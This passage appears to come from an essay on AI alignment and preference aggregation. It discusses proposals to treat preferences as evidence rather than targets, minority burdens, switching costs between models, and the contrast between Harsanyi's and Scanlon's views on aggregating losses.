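Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters and shouldn't themselves be the target of alignment. A comparison may record what an annotator would enjoy, what they think is best overall, or how well a response meets an instruction such as "be harmless", and these can conflict. Even if most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, that doesn't settle whether the model should reproduce them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

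*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interaction with AI shapes people's preferences. If a model gave A so often that the 40% came to like it, the model's win rate would rise to 100%. That figure would not show whether those users had changed their minds for good reasons or had merely got used to A.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit each system's role and are negotiated by the people the system affects. A good assistant, for example, would respect its user's values without disregarding everyone else's. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats preferences as evidence, and warns that a model can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities.

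If people can't agree on a standard, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say developers can use norms people would hypothetically agree to, and different groups can run separate systems where this does little harm to others. They also expect people to agree more easily on general principles than on how to compare everyone's utilities. Kazeev and Phan object that negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values, so they want fixed limits.

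Developers also have a practical reason to keep preferences. If a developer can set aside what minority users say they want in favour of what their values supposedly imply, those users lose one of their few ways to show that the model is failing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't propose discarding preferences, and they distinguish the rule used to combine judgments from the goal it serves. A majority vote could still be a sensible rule for some prompts, if the developer checks whether it serves people well.

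### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these disputes depend on how easily people can use another model. Suppose that in the 60-40 example a rival model always gives B, and that switching to it costs a user c units of utility. If the first model always gives A and the smaller group switches, average utility is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − c).

This is 0.96 if c is 0.1, compared with an average of 0.76 across both groups from a single model that always gives B. The two-model arrangement is better whenever c is below 0.6. A utilitarian who favours B could therefore change sides after learning that switching is easy. But the rival model has to be different in the right way, and Elle's finding that reward models tend to match the same groups poorly is a reason to doubt that it would be.

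Researchers could also measure how much people lose when they don't get their favourite, whether the same people lose across many prompts, and whether annotators are right more often than chance about a particular kind of fact. The answers would show how often the moral theories imply different policies. If minorities overlapped so little that everyone won on most prompts, Guinier and a majoritarian would have much less to disagree about.

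Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Suppose one response leaves a single user 0.8 worse off, and the only alternative leaves each of 99 other users 0.1 worse off. Harsanyi would add up the 99 losses, get 9.9, and choose the first response. Scanlon would compare 0.8 with 0.1 and probably choose the second.
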